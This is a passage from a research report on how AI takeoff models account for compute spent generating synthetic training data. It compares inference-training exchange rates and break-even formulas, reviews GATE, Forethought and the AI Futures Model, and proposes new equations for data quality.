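The data behind the 2023 rates mostly come from systems built between 2020 and 2022. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared newer models during a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Ruiloba Portilla grouped the models by estimated training compute and by the number of tokens they generated during a test, then averaged the ten best scores in each group to find how many tokens models at each level of training compute need to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a science test.

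Models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens and models trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 OOM, in line with Villalobos and Atkinson's range of 1 to 2. But the token counts give a smaller number:

log10(1,600,000 / 111,300) = log10(14.4) ≈ 1.16

That is 1.2 OOM after rounding. A difference of 1.4 OOM would be a factor of 25, so the models with less training would have needed 2.8 million tokens. Perhaps the factor of 14.4 became 1.4 by mistake.

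The higher figure probably doesn't include a correction for the compute each token takes. The described method counts only tokens, and a correction would probably lower the figure, because models with less training compute tend to be smaller and use fewer FLOP per token. To raise 1.16 to 1.4, the models with less training compute would have to use 1.75 times as many FLOP per token as models with ten times their training compute.

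OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, allow a rough estimate of the correction. The larger one had 9 times as much training compute and has 5.1 billion active parameters to the smaller one's 3.6 billion, so each of its tokens takes about 1.4 times as many FLOP, or 0.15 OOM more. Adjusting this slightly for a tenfold gap in training compute and subtracting it from 1.16 gives an exchange rate of about 1.0. If active parameters instead grew with the square root of training compute, as under Chinchilla scaling, the rate would be about 0.7. Correcting for FLOP per token therefore widens the gap between 1.2 and 1.4 instead of explaining it.

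Neither number is precise enough for this to matter much. Each group of models covers half an OOM of training compute, so models in two groups labelled 1 OOM apart could differ by 0.5 to 1.5 OOM. At those extremes, 1.16 OOM of tokens would mean an exchange rate of 2.3 or 0.8 before any correction for FLOP. Training compute is also an estimate for most closed models.

The comparison also seems to mix reasoning models with models that answer directly. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. If each total covers one pass through the test, the models with more training compute wrote about 560 tokens per question, which is typical of a direct answer. Those with less wrote about 8,100, which is typical of a reasoning trace, so they were probably reasoning models. Reasoning models have to learn to use the extra tokens, often by training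 on generated traces. Some of what looks like inference replacing training may therefore come from compute used earlier to generate traces, possibly with a larger teacher model and not counted in the 10^24.

The rate also depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla found that extra tokens raised the larger gpt-oss model's score on SciCode, a scientific programming test, 5.15 times as fast as the smaller one's. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, the smaller model gained more. Across several tests, scores levelled off as models used more tokens, and this held for the models released in each half-year.

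Simplified mathematical models lead to similar conclusions. In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), sampling more answers is a better use of compute than more training if the task is easy enough and a good grader chooses among the answers, but the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) derives the best split of compute between training and repeated attempts when training also makes results improve faster with repeated attempts. As long as that effect continues, a lab should put more compute into training than a fixed exchange rate between training and inference compute implies.

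An exchange rate of roughly 1 is still a reasonable guess for tasks like GPQA Diamond. Using it for research tasks that take days would be risky, because a model without enough training may fail at them however long it works.

### Paying per query and paying once

All these rates concern inference that has to be repeated for every query. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, distinguishes this from inference that a lab uses as part of training. If a model has to think ten times as long to give a good answer, it has to do so again for the next user. If the lab uses the long answers to train a model that gives equally good short ones, it only has to generate the long answers once. Every copy of the trained model then has the improvement in its weights.

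In Erdil's equation, compute spent generating training data belongs with T, even though the chips are running inference, because it doesn't grow with the number of users. A lab that classified its compute by what the chips were doing could seem to use too much for inference even if it had divided its compute correctly between one-off and repeated uses.

The number of queries determines which is cheaper. The following break-even formula is this report's own, and its example numbers are illustrative. It uses the same D, p and e as the cost ratio (accepted tokens, acceptance rate and training passes). If the teacher and student both have N active parameters, generating the data takes 2N · D/p FLOP and training on it takes 6N · e · D. Thinking for Δ more tokens takes 2N · Δ on every query. Setting the one-off cost equal to the cost of longer thinking over Q queries gives

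Q = D · (1/p + 3e) / Δ

The size of the model cancels out. Suppose a model normally writes 2,000 tokens per query but would need 20,000 to be accurate enough, so Δ is 18,000. The lab generates traces, keeps one token in eight, and trains once on 4.3 billion accepted tokens, as many as in R1's main dataset. If the new model is equally accurate with 2,000 tokens, then

Q = 4.3 billion · (8 + 3) / 18,000 ≈ 2.6 million

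Below 2.6 million queries it takes less compute to let the old model think longer, and above that it takes less to generate the data. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption changed | Break-even number of queries |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6 million |
| Training replaces only half of the extra thinking | 5.3 million |
| The model needs 4,000 tokens per query instead of 20,000 | 24 million |
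| One token in 100 passes the check | 25 million |
| Experiments take ten times as much compute as generation and training together | 29 million |

The formula leaves out the compute for checking, which would raise these numbers. Altman described a volume of 100 billion tokens a day, which would be 50 million queries of 2,000 tokens each. If the new training helped with 1% of those queries, the lab would break even in about five days under the original assumptions, or about two months with the large experiment budget. For a single difficult proof, letting the model think makes more sense than training it further.

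This is partly why high inference costs may not last. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million tokens. Each token was more expensive, so the total cost fell less sharply, to about a third. Training on good reasoning traces is one way to get such savings, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the savings came from generated data.

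Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models also use more inference because they are taking on larger tasks. Even a very well-trained model needs many tokens to write a large program. The break-even formula applies only to thinking that better training could make unnecessary.

Epoch's exchange rates roughly indicate how good generated training data could be. If 1 to 2 OOM more inference gives a model the performance of one with ten times the training compute, a lab can collect answers of that quality from the model it already has. The large range for repeated sampling when answers are easy to check is especially relevant, because the lab can choose problems whose answers it knows. It can also make far more attempts per problem than it could for every customer, since it needs only enough accepted answers to fill a dataset.

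But the rates don't measure how much of that quality the next model will keep. Repeated sampling and tree search don't change the weights, so nothing carries over from one query to the next. A lab that trains on the results also has to know how many examples the student model needs, and whether it improves on problems unlike those in the data. The answers may change if the lab repeats the process with each new model. Epoch's later list of ways to trade training for inference includes distillation, but gives no exchange rate for it.

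The benefit of using more compute to generate training data depends on how much data a lab already has and what the additional examples teach, so a rate for inference per query can't be assumed to apply to generation compute as a whole. If a model performs like one with ten times the training compute when it uses 100 times as much inference on each query, a lab won't necessarily get the same improvement by using 100 times as much compute to generate data.

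Ord's estimate, which compares two charts OpenAI published for o1, comes closer to the one-off case. As Epoch AI recounts it, 100 times more inference raised o1's score on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, much of which is itself generation compute. Epoch considers the estimate weak because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and better training methods can more than double the slope. The factor of 10,000 also doesn't show how much compute the training would take, because that depends on the size of the original run. If reinforcement learning took 0.5% as much compute as pre-training, doing 100 times more of it would take half as much compute as pre-training.

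## Where do existing takeoff models put the compute that generates data?

The lab in the earlier example spends a million GPU-hours generating mathematics solutions and 10 million training a successor that would have taken 15 million on the old data. To represent this, a takeoff model needs one variable for the million GPU-hours and another that rises because the data is better. The best-known models have neither, so the compute and the benefit have to go into whichever variables seem closest, and sometimes no variable fits one of them. The application of this example to each model is this report's own, and its numbers are illustrative.

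### Software as ideas and algorithms

*GATE* and several other models build on one by the researcher Tom Davidson, which Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published in 2023. Davidson wanted to know how long AI would take to get from automating 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to automating all of them. He measures the distance in effective compute for the largest training run:

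effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add. Davidson's best guess is that full automation takes 4 orders of magnitude more effective compute than 20% automation, though he considers 1 to 8 plausible. Without help from AI, effective compute would grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, so takeoff would last eight years. When AI automates a growing share of research and of the economy, his best-guess settings give a takeoff of five years. The median across many simulations with varied settings is three years.

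At $2 per GPU-hour, the lab pays $2 million for generation and $20 million for training. A modeller who counts generation as part of the training run raises the run's cost by 10% and its effective compute by 0.04 orders of magnitude (OOM), which is a month of growth at half an OOM a year. But the data made training 1.5 times as effective, which is a gain of 0.18 OOM, or about four months of growth.

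The other three months would have to come from software, but Davidson defines software progress as better ideas and algorithms for training, a definition that excludes a set of correct solutions. He lists the omission of data and environments (the simulated settings in which models practise tasks) among the framework's limitations.

A modeller could also treat generation as research labour. Davidson's model tracks the chips available for running AI, and once AI can do a research task, running it adds to the effort that improves software. Writing practice solutions could be one of those tasks. The solutions would then work like new ideas, with the same diminishing returns. Each solution would add less if the lab had already improved its software in an unrelated way, such as by updating weights faster. It's unclear why that should be true of data.

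### A phase of training or a research expense

*GATE* places AI development inside a model of the whole economy. An imaginary planner divides resources between consumption, chips, research and other investment, and divides the chips between training AI and running it. The size of the largest training run, C_T, grows by whatever effective compute D the planner gives to training:

dC_T/dt = D

Training is therefore continuous, with no separate runs. To justify this, a footnote lists the many phases of modern training, including "synthetic data generation and training". On that reading, the million GPU-hours fall under D in the equation.

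It also adds each FLOP of generation to C_T at the same fixed value as a FLOP of updating weights. In the example, C_T rises from 10 million GPU-hours to 11 million, but the successor is as good as one trained for 15 million, so each GPU-hour of generation is worth five of training. If the model could already solve every problem, generating more solutions would be worth almost nothing, but C_T would still rise to 11 million.

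The other candidate is research spending. In the software law, which is the standard one from the start of this report, research input is total investment in software R&D, measured in dollars. Salaries and chips both count, so the $2 million could go there. The choice between the two matters:

| | Generation counted in D | Generation counted in software R&D |
|---|---|---|
| What it increases | The largest training run | Software efficiency, S |
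| What benefits | Models that build on that run | All compute, including chips that serve customers |
| Effect of stopping, if generation is a fifth of the total | C_T grows 20% more slowly | S grows 8.5% more slowly |

The last figure uses GATE's default λ of 0.4, which gives 0.8^0.4 ≈ 0.915. S multiplies the whole stock of compute, so a lasting slowdown in S affects everything else in the economy that runs on chips, even though the loss looks smaller.

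GATE also has an equation for amplification:

C_(T+ι) = C_T · ι^(1/m)

Here ι (iota) is the factor by which a model can increase its inference compute on a task, and m is the exchange rate that the previous section called c. GATE takes m to be between 1 and 2, following Villalobos and Atkinson. In its worked example, a model trained with 10^30 FLOP can use 100 times more inference compute, and m = 2. The square root of 100 is 10, so the model can match one trained with 10^31 FLOP that doesn't use the extra inference. With m = 1, it could match one trained with 10^32 FLOP.

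This quantity determines the share of tasks that AI can automate. Between a starting threshold and full automation, the share rises by the same amount each time the quantity grows by an order of magnitude. If the two points are four orders of magnitude apart, as in Davidson's best guess, the extra inference in the example lets AI take over a quarter of the tasks it couldn't do at the start.

In GATE, inference amplification doesn't directly improve the next training run, because the multiplier ι appears in the equation for automation but not in the equation for C_T. Amplification can let a model trained with 10^30 FLOP work at the level of a 10^31 model, but its successor still starts from 10^30. A real lab could keep the long answers and train on them. In GATE, amplification helps the next model only through economic growth. AI automates more work, the economy produces more, and the planner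 invests some of the extra output in chips and research.

If generation belongs in D, better software makes it more valuable, because D is measured in effective compute. When S doubles, a chip contributes twice as much to C_T, whether it is updating weights or generating traces. This gain depends only on S, so a much better teacher with the same S would add no more per FLOP than a poor one.

*GATE* acknowledges that it leaves out the availability and quality of data, which it calls "non-compute inputs". This is in tension with the footnote, which treats generating data as a use of training compute by labs. The omission also means that the planner makes no decisions about data. If useful human text ran out, the planner could not move chips to generating data, and would have no reason to, because the shortage would not slow anything down in the model.

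### Experiment compute held constant

Davidson's later work at Forethought widens the definition of software to include data, so the benefit of the solutions has a clear place. He and Daniel Eth first concentrated on estimating r, the returns to software R&D. With Tom Houlden he then built a simulation that starts once AI has taken over all AI research. Its equations are

dS/dt = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)

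R = (b · L)^α · (c · C)^(1−α)

L = d · S

Here β is what this report has called φ, L is the cognitive labour of automated researchers, and C is compute for experiments, which stays constant. The letters a, b, c and d are constants, and α is the weight of labour relative to experiments. Putting the second and third equations into the first and dividing by S gives the growth rate:

(dS/dt)/S = constant · S^(λα−β) · C^(λ(1−α))

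With the median settings of α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, the exponent on S is 0.05 and the exponent on C is 0.3. The returns r are λα/β, or 1.2, so growth accelerates, though only slightly at first. Each doubling of S takes about 3.4% less time than the one before.

In these equations, C includes the chips that run experiments, and the constant d depends on the chips that run the automated researchers. Neither covers chips that generate training data. If the lab moves a fifth of its experiment chips to data generation, software progress slows by 6.5% (0.8^0.3 = 0.935), and no other term rises to offset this. The value of r stays the same, so at the median settings progress returns to its original pace after two more doublings of S. The model therefore treats the move as a modest loss, however good the data is.

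Better data can raise S substantially in Forethought's model. The model measures S in copies of AI researchers, so S doubles when an improvement is as useful as having twice as many copies. Davidson and Houlden estimate that doubling training efficiency doubles S twice, because a lab can use the gain to train more capable AI researchers. The mathematics solutions made training 1.5 times as efficient, so by this estimate S would rise by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25. That seems generous for a dataset that may do little to improve a model's ability to do research.

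Data matters even more to the estimate of how far software can improve. Davidson and Houlden estimate this limit by asking how much more efficient AI training could become than human learning. Three of the seven sources of improvement they list concern data: a brain has very few experiences to learn from relative to its number of synapses, most of those experiences are irrelevant to AI research, and the relevant ones are far from ideal teaching material.

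| Source of improvement over human learning | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| More data | 10× | 100,000× |
| More relevant data | 3× | 10× |
| Data of higher quality | 3× | 300× |
| The three together | 90× (2.0 OOM) | 300 million× (8.5 OOM) |
| Four improvements to the learning algorithm | 81× (1.9 OOM) | 300,000× (5.5 OOM) |

The totals are the products of the entries. Measured in OOM, data accounts for half of the possible improvement at the low end and about three fifths at the high end. (Davidson and Houlden lower their top figure from 14 OOM to 10, partly because the sources may overlap, but don't say which ones they would cut.) All of these numbers involve a lot of guesswork. Still, in the simulation, at least half of the possible improvement beyond human learning comes from better data, and producing that data uses none of the lab's chips.

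Forethought mentions the compute used to generate data as a caveat to its simulation, which assumes that each doubling of effective compute will improve capabilities as much as it has in the past. Davidson and Houlden call this assumption arguably aggressive because labs may have to use significant compute to generate high-quality data, which they didn't need to do before. They add that new architectures could instead make the assumption too conservative.

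Davidson later called the failure to think carefully about data one of the biggest weaknesses of the model, and of most thinking about the intelligence explosion. He was replying to a reader who pointed out that much recent progress came from having enough compute to use text that already existed, and who asked whether the model assumes that automated researchers will find or generate more. Davidson said AIs would have to obtain the data themselves, by finding untapped sources, building virtual environments and carrying out tasks to create examples for fine-tuning. He thought it unlikely that they would have anything as easy to use as the internet. But he added that internet text is badly suited to teaching many practical tasks, so with abundant labour they might design something much better. He analysed data bottlenecks separately in 2026.

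Part of the work Davidson describes already fits the model. Finding sources and designing environments is cognitive labour, so it belongs in L, which grows as the AI improves. But the equations have no input for the large number of chips needed to carry out the tasks, often many times over to get a few good examples.

### A budget with three fixed shares

The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides a lab's compute more finely than the other models do. Fixed percentages go to training, to experiments and to running automated coders. In simplified form, its equations are

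X = (w · C^(ζρ) + (1 − w) · L^(λρ))^(1/ρ)

dS/dt = S^(1−β) · taste · X

effective compute = T · S

X is the rate at which the lab completes experiments. It depends on experiment compute C and on coding labour L, which includes people and AI coders. The exponents ζ (default 0.65) and λ (default about 0.5) give each input diminishing returns. The weight w and the exponent ρ determine how compute and labour combine. Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, and an AI's taste improves as effective compute grows.

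The million GPU-hours don't fit any of the three shares, since the chips are not updating weights, testing research ideas or writing the lab's code. The benefit goes into S by assumption, because the model implicitly treats progress in data as proportional to progress in algorithms, according to the AI Futures Project. If automated researchers make algorithms improve five times as fast, data in the model also improves five times as fast, whether or not the lab has the chips to generate it.

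The model's test for acceleration has the same gap, since a lab can pass it without any additional compute for data. The test is whether a "taste-only singularity" occurs, meaning that after full automation, better research taste alone makes each doubling of the speed-up from AI take less time than the last. In the December 2025 version, this happened in 38% of simulations, while in the median case each doubling took 20% longer than the one before.

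Yet an earlier forecast from the same group did budget for data generation. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading company will use about 20% of its compute to generate synthetic training data, 35% for research experiments and only 5 to 10% to run its AI researchers. Data generation would take two to four times as much compute as running the researchers. Using these numbers in the later model would require merging the 20% with another share. Adding it to experiments would raise their share from 35% to 55%. Adding it to the compute for running AIs would make that share three to five times as large, and the model would count the extra compute as running more AI coders.

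Since the shares are fixed, the simulated lab can't move chips to data generation when data becomes scarce or when its models get better at producing it. One of the developers has said they didn't let the lab choose the best division because they expected this to affect the results less than other improvements would, and because "best" was hard to define. For example, a lab maximising its effective compute at the end of the year would put all its chips into experiments, then switch them all to training on a certain date, and building such deadlines into the model seemed unnatural. Optimising could also make the equations harder to solve. The developer suspected that the fixed shares were out of balance, so that moving a chip from coders to experiments would change the rate of progress.

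Data affects the forecasts through the developers' judgemental adjustments to the model's output. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the developers, moved the median date for fully automated coding from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of unknown mistakes in the model and possible data bottlenecks. He guessed that modelling data would lengthen timelines a bit, at least if labs can't fully rely on synthetic data.

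In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began to simulate the training run of the leading model. Before that, better algorithms took effect as soon as researchers found them. Now the lab must first train a model with them, which makes takeoff somewhat slower. The assumption about data did not change, so the lab still never waits for training data. The project also wrote that the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". Generated data may be one reason, because two labs with equal training runs can differ greatly in how much compute they used to prepare the data.

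By November, METR, which evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

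For their new forecasts, Lifland and colleagues kept the equations and selected the simulations that matched METR's estimate, so the forecasts still tie data to algorithms. The team considered changing the model's parameters and structure but reached no strong conclusions about what had gone wrong. Better generated data could partly explain the error, or the model could have underestimated how much AI helps with coding and research. A single estimate of overall speed isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

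### What generation takes away from experiments

If a lab has a fixed number of chips, those that write training data can't run experiments. How much this slows research depends on whether additional AI labour can make up for the missing experiments. Economists describe this with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, the form that the AI Futures Model uses for X. Without the extra exponents it is

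R = (w · C^ρ + (1 − w) · L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

and the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is 1/(1 − ρ). When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can replace almost any amount of compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and research eventually stalls if only one of them grows. At σ = 0 the scarcer input alone determines how much research gets done.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, from data on four leading AI labs and got two conflicting results. Using the labs' total research compute, they found a σ of about 2.6, so labour and compute were good substitutes. They then adjusted compute for the size of the most advanced models, assuming that the important experiments use models near that size. The labs have many more chips than before, but each such experiment also takes much more compute. With this measure,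 σ was about zero, so labour could not replace compute.

Forethought assumes a σ of exactly 1. The AI Futures Project uses a median ρ of −0.155, which gives a σ of 0.87. The next table shows what each value implies if labour and compute have equal weight and both start at 1. The table takes only σ from each source.

| σ | Source | Research input with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | Loss if a fifth of the compute then moves to data generation |
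|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | Whitfill and Wu, total research compute | 4.6 | 330 | 0.3% |
| 1 | Forethought | 3.2 | 32 | 11% |
| 0.87 | AI Futures Project | 2.9 | 13 | 15% |
| 0 | Whitfill and Wu, experiments near the largest scale | 1 | 1 | 20% |

(The 11% is larger than the 6.5% calculated earlier for Forethought because that figure was for the growth of S and so included λ.)

With plenty of AI labour and a σ of 2.6, a lab could give a fifth of its research chips to data generation and its research would barely slow. But with a σ near zero, research would slow by a fifth, and the generated data would have to make up for that. Both estimates of σ come from the same four companies, so the amount that data generation would slow research in a software intelligence explosion is much less certain than the number of GPU-hours it would use.

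These values of σ may also reflect some data generation, since measures of research compute based on companies' spending probably include it. A modeller who uses such a measure counts generation as part of C, where a GPU-hour of writing solutions counts the same as a GPU-hour of testing a new architecture. The benefit of the generated data then appears as research progress.

### Cost, benefit and feedback

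The last column of this table is about a feedback loop in which a better AI model produces better training data from the same compute. Several takeoff models include something close to this loop, but only because they count data as a result of research.

| Model | Place of the cost | Place of the benefit | Do better models make generation more productive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model (Open Philanthropy) | Dollars for the largest training run, or AI research labour | Nowhere under its definition of software; S if the definition also covers data | Only if generation counts as a research task that AI can automate |
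| *GATE* | D, as a phase of training, or investment in software R&D | C_T, at the same rate as other training, or S | Better software raises the value of each FLOP in D, but a better teacher or longer thinking doesn't |
| Forethought | Nowhere, except as a reduction in C if the chips come from experiments | S | Only through L, because better AI does more research and S includes data |
| AI Futures Model (AI Futures Project) | None of the three shares | S, in proportion to progress in algorithms | By assumption, at the same rate as research on algorithms |
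| Whitfill and Wu | Research compute, if the measure comes from total spending | Research progress | Only as additional research labour |

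## How could data generation be written as its own term?

As its own term in a takeoff model, generation compute (G) could count as extra training, multiply the value of training, improve each new model in a series, or build up a separate stock of data quality. The four equations below are this report's own, built from published parts, and their example numbers are illustrative unless a source is named. E is effective compute, and T and S are training compute and software efficiency, as before.

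### Adding generation to training

The simplest equation adds the two kinds of compute:

E = S · (T + G)

An hour of chip time then has the same value whether it is used to update weights or generate solutions. Doubling G raises E by G's share of T + G. For the lab that uses 1 million GPU-hours for generation and 10 million for training, the increase is 1/11, or about 9%. A modeller needs to know only T and G, because S is whatever explains the rest of the model's capability.

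Regulators need a sum of this kind because a legal threshold applies to a single total, but they still have to decide which data generation to include. The European Commission's guidelines count synthetic data generation in general. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a narrower rule. It would count generation if the data depend on the current state of the model in training, and exclude it if other training projects could reuse the data. The answers that R1 generated during reinforcement learning would count. Its stored dataset, which DeepSeek also used to fine-tune six other models, probably would not. Developers could also skip detailed records for operations that together take less than 20% of training compute, which would cover the million GPU-hours in the example.

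Adding generation compute (G) to training compute (T) is a poor description of how models improve. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. According to Erben and colleagues, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and about 10^11 to train on it, so G was 540 times T. If E were S · (T + G), removing all the training would have lowered effective compute by 0.2%, even though the program would have learned nothing without it.

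Filtering makes this worse, because rejected traces raise G and therefore E. Suppose the teacher and student are the same size and the student trains on the data once. If one trace in eight passes the check, generating the traces takes 16 units of compute for every 6 units of training, or 22 in total. If one in a hundred passes, the total is 206. The lab ends up with the same amount of data, but its effective compute appears to be about nine times as high. Compute spent on checking adds to the total in the same way.

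A modeller could write S · (T + w · G), where w is the weight given to generation (5 in the example). But a fixed weight would make the hundredth million hours of generation as valuable as the first, which is implausible for any one set of problems.

### A one-off multiplier

Multiplying avoids the AlphaGo Zero problem, because generation is then worth nothing without training:

E = S · T · (G/G0)^(1/m)

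G0 is the compute spent generating the data the lab already uses, so the multiplier starts at 1. This equation is the one *GATE* uses for longer thinking at deployment, applied here to training. Doubling G multiplies E by 2^(1/m), which is between 1.4 and 2 for *GATE*'s range of m. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that one OOM of inference is equivalent to 0.7 OOM of pre-training. That corresponds to an m of about 1.4, so each doubling of G would multiply E by about 1.6.

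These values all come from deployment and are probably too generous for training data, where the extra inference goes into questions that the student may never be given again. The planner in *GATE* can also reserve extra inference for the tasks that need it, so raising the limit never makes the outcome worse, whereas a lab has to pay for a dataset before it knows which traces will help.

To estimate m for data, a lab could train several copies of a model with the same T and the same methods, but use a different G to generate each copy's data. It would also need a scaling curve to convert differences in capability into differences in effective compute. If ten times as much generation raised effective compute by a factor of 1.4, m would be 1/log10(1.4), or about 6.8. Doubling G would then raise E by 11%.

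The size of the teacher matters in such an experiment. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. The largest model has no larger teacher to learn from, so an m fitted to small students would overstate the effect of data generation at the frontier.

If a lab's hardware is fixed and constant shares of its chips go to training and generation, T and G/G0 don't change, so E grows exactly as fast as S. Raising generation's share raises E only once. If m is 2 and S triples every year, doubling G puts the lab about four months ahead of its old path permanently. This leaves out the effect of taking the chips from other uses and any speed-up in research from having a better model. When the lab gets more chips, E grows faster than it would without the data generation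 term. Doubling T and G together multiplies E by 2^(1 + 1/m), or 2.8 if m is 2.

Only accepted traces help the student, so G should be multiplied by p/(1 + v), where p is the acceptance rate and v is the compute for checking a trace, as a multiple of the compute for writing it. If one in eight traces is accepted and checking takes as much compute as writing, a sixteenth of G goes into traces that the lab keeps. If p and v never change, they cancel out of G/G0. But if the lab moves to harder problems and p falls from 1/8 to 1/32, the same G produces a quarter as much accepted data, and at m = 2 the multiplier falls by half.

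That can't be the whole effect, because labs choose harder problems and stricter filters to get better data. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* guesses that in 2024 OpenAI generated about 500 trillion tokens with GPT-4o and kept roughly one in 16. It also guesses that OpenAI used 5 trillion unfiltered tokens from a larger model, Orion. The multiplier can represent how many tokens each method yields, but any difference in token quality has to go into m or G0.

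### Repeated rounds

A model can also learn from a teacher of its own size if the teacher gets more time to think. The lab trains a successor on the amplified answers, amplifies the successor, and starts again. If E_n is the effective compute that the model in round n performs at without amplification, then

E_(n+1) = E_n · a^f

The amplification a is the factor by which extra inference raises the model's performance, measured in effective compute E. The kept share f is the fraction of that gain, on a logarithmic scale, that the successor keeps without the extra inference. Algorithms and training compute per round stay the same. If a is 10 and f is 0.5, each round multiplies E by 10^0.5, or about 3.2.

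Ord describes AlphaGo Zero's training as this kind of process. The program started with a random network that estimated which moves were good and the chance of winning. In each round, two copies played 25,000 games, using the network's estimates to search through thousands of possible continuations before every move. Training then brought the network's initial estimates closer to the moves chosen by search, which improved the next search. Ord suggests the same method could work for language models, with long reasoning in place of search.

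What happens after the first round depends on f. The middle columns of this table start with f = 1/2. The last column is for a model that solves 10% of a fixed set of problems before the first round.

| Round | Total gain if f stays at a half | Total gain if f halves each round | Share of a fixed problem set solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2× | 3.2× | 32% |
| 2 | 10× | 5.6× | 56% |
| 3 | 32× | 7.5× | 75% |
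| 4 | 100× | 8.7× | 87% |
| 5 | 316× | 9.3× | 93% |
| Limit | None | 10× | 100% |

If f is constant, growth is exponential in the number of rounds. If f starts at a half and halves each round, the kept shares (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on) add up to 1, so the total gain cannot exceed one full amplification of 10×.

Filtering can produce the second pattern even if f never falls. If a model solves 10% of its problems, discarding the failures leaves only correct solutions, a tenfold improvement over its typical attempt. A successor that keeps half of this improvement on a logarithmic scale solves 32%. Filtering its attempts can then improve them only 3.2-fold, and the gains shrink in every later round. Success on one set of problems isn't the same as effective compute, but filtering does face this limit. As the acceptance rate rises, each correct solution takes less compute to generate, but the model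 has less left to learn from it. To keep a at 10, the lab has to find harder problems each round and be able to check the answers.

AlphaGo Zero eventually stopped improving for a different reason. Its network could no longer learn to predict what the search would find. According to Ord, it plateaued after 40 days of training, when its Elo rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of about ten to one. Search was still adding more than 2,000 points, so a was still very large, but f had fallen to about zero. Even so, training had by then made the network without search roughly as strong as a professional player.

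Exponential growth per round is also not necessarily exponential growth over time. If the first round takes a month and each later one takes twice as long as the one before, perhaps because the student has to be larger, five rounds take 31 months instead of the five they would take at a constant pace. Ord lists several reasons why the process might disappoint for language models, including growing models, slow steps, an early plateau and the need for years of engineering work.

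The effect of doubling G depends on how the lab uses it. The lab could amplify more in each round. If a grows with G as in the multiplier, with m = 2, it rises from 10 to 14 and each round gives 3.8× instead of 3.2×, so the total after five rounds is about 750× instead of 316×. Alternatively, the lab could complete ten rounds in the time of five, which also takes twice as much training compute and gives a total of 100,000×. This strongly favors short rounds if a successor keeps just as much from half the compute per unit of progress, but f would probably fall if the lab trained after every few examples.

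Fitting this equation requires a series of models that differ only in their round, each tested with and without amplification. A model's two test results give a, and the next model's result without amplification then gives f. At least two rounds are needed to tell a constant f from a falling one.

### A law of motion for data quality

Takeoff models usually run in continuous time and already have a law for S. Data can have a similar one. The data-quality multiplier (Q) is the part of software efficiency that comes from better training data, and A is the part that comes from algorithms, so S = A × Q. Then

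(dQ/dt)/Q = κ · Q^(−ψ) · (S·G)^μ

The constant κ (kappa) sets the overall rate of improvement, and the exponent ψ (psi) determines how quickly good data becomes harder to improve, like φ in the law for software. The exponent μ (mu) determines how much faster quality rises when the lab generates more data at once. G is multiplied by S because a better model should produce more useful data with the same chips.

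Doubling G multiplies the growth rate of Q by 2^μ at first. As Q rises, further improvements become harder and the advantage in growth fades. For example, let μ = 0.5 and ψ = 1.5, hold A and G constant, and choose κ so that Q doubles in the first year:

| Years | Q with the original G | Q with twice the G | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 15.1 | 1.38 |

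The ratio approaches 1.41, the same as for the one-off multiplier with m = 2. More generally, if ψ is larger than μ and algorithms don't change, doubling G eventually raises Q by a factor of 2^(μ/(ψ−μ)). The two equations then give the same long-run result, and the law of motion also gives the time it takes to reach it.

The term Q^(−ψ) is necessary because Q is also part of S. Without it, better data would speed up the production of better data, and nothing would slow this down. In the example with ψ set to zero, Q becomes infinite after two years, even with no new algorithms or chips. The same happens eventually for any positive μ.

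Leaving S out of the equation would be the opposite mistake. A lab would then improve its data as fast with a weak teacher as with a strong one, and better algorithms would have no effect on it. In the example, Q would reach 6.3 after ten years instead of 11. Omitting S also assumes that generated data creates no feedback loop, which a modeller may want to test. With S included, whether the loop accelerates depends largely on how ψ compares with μ.

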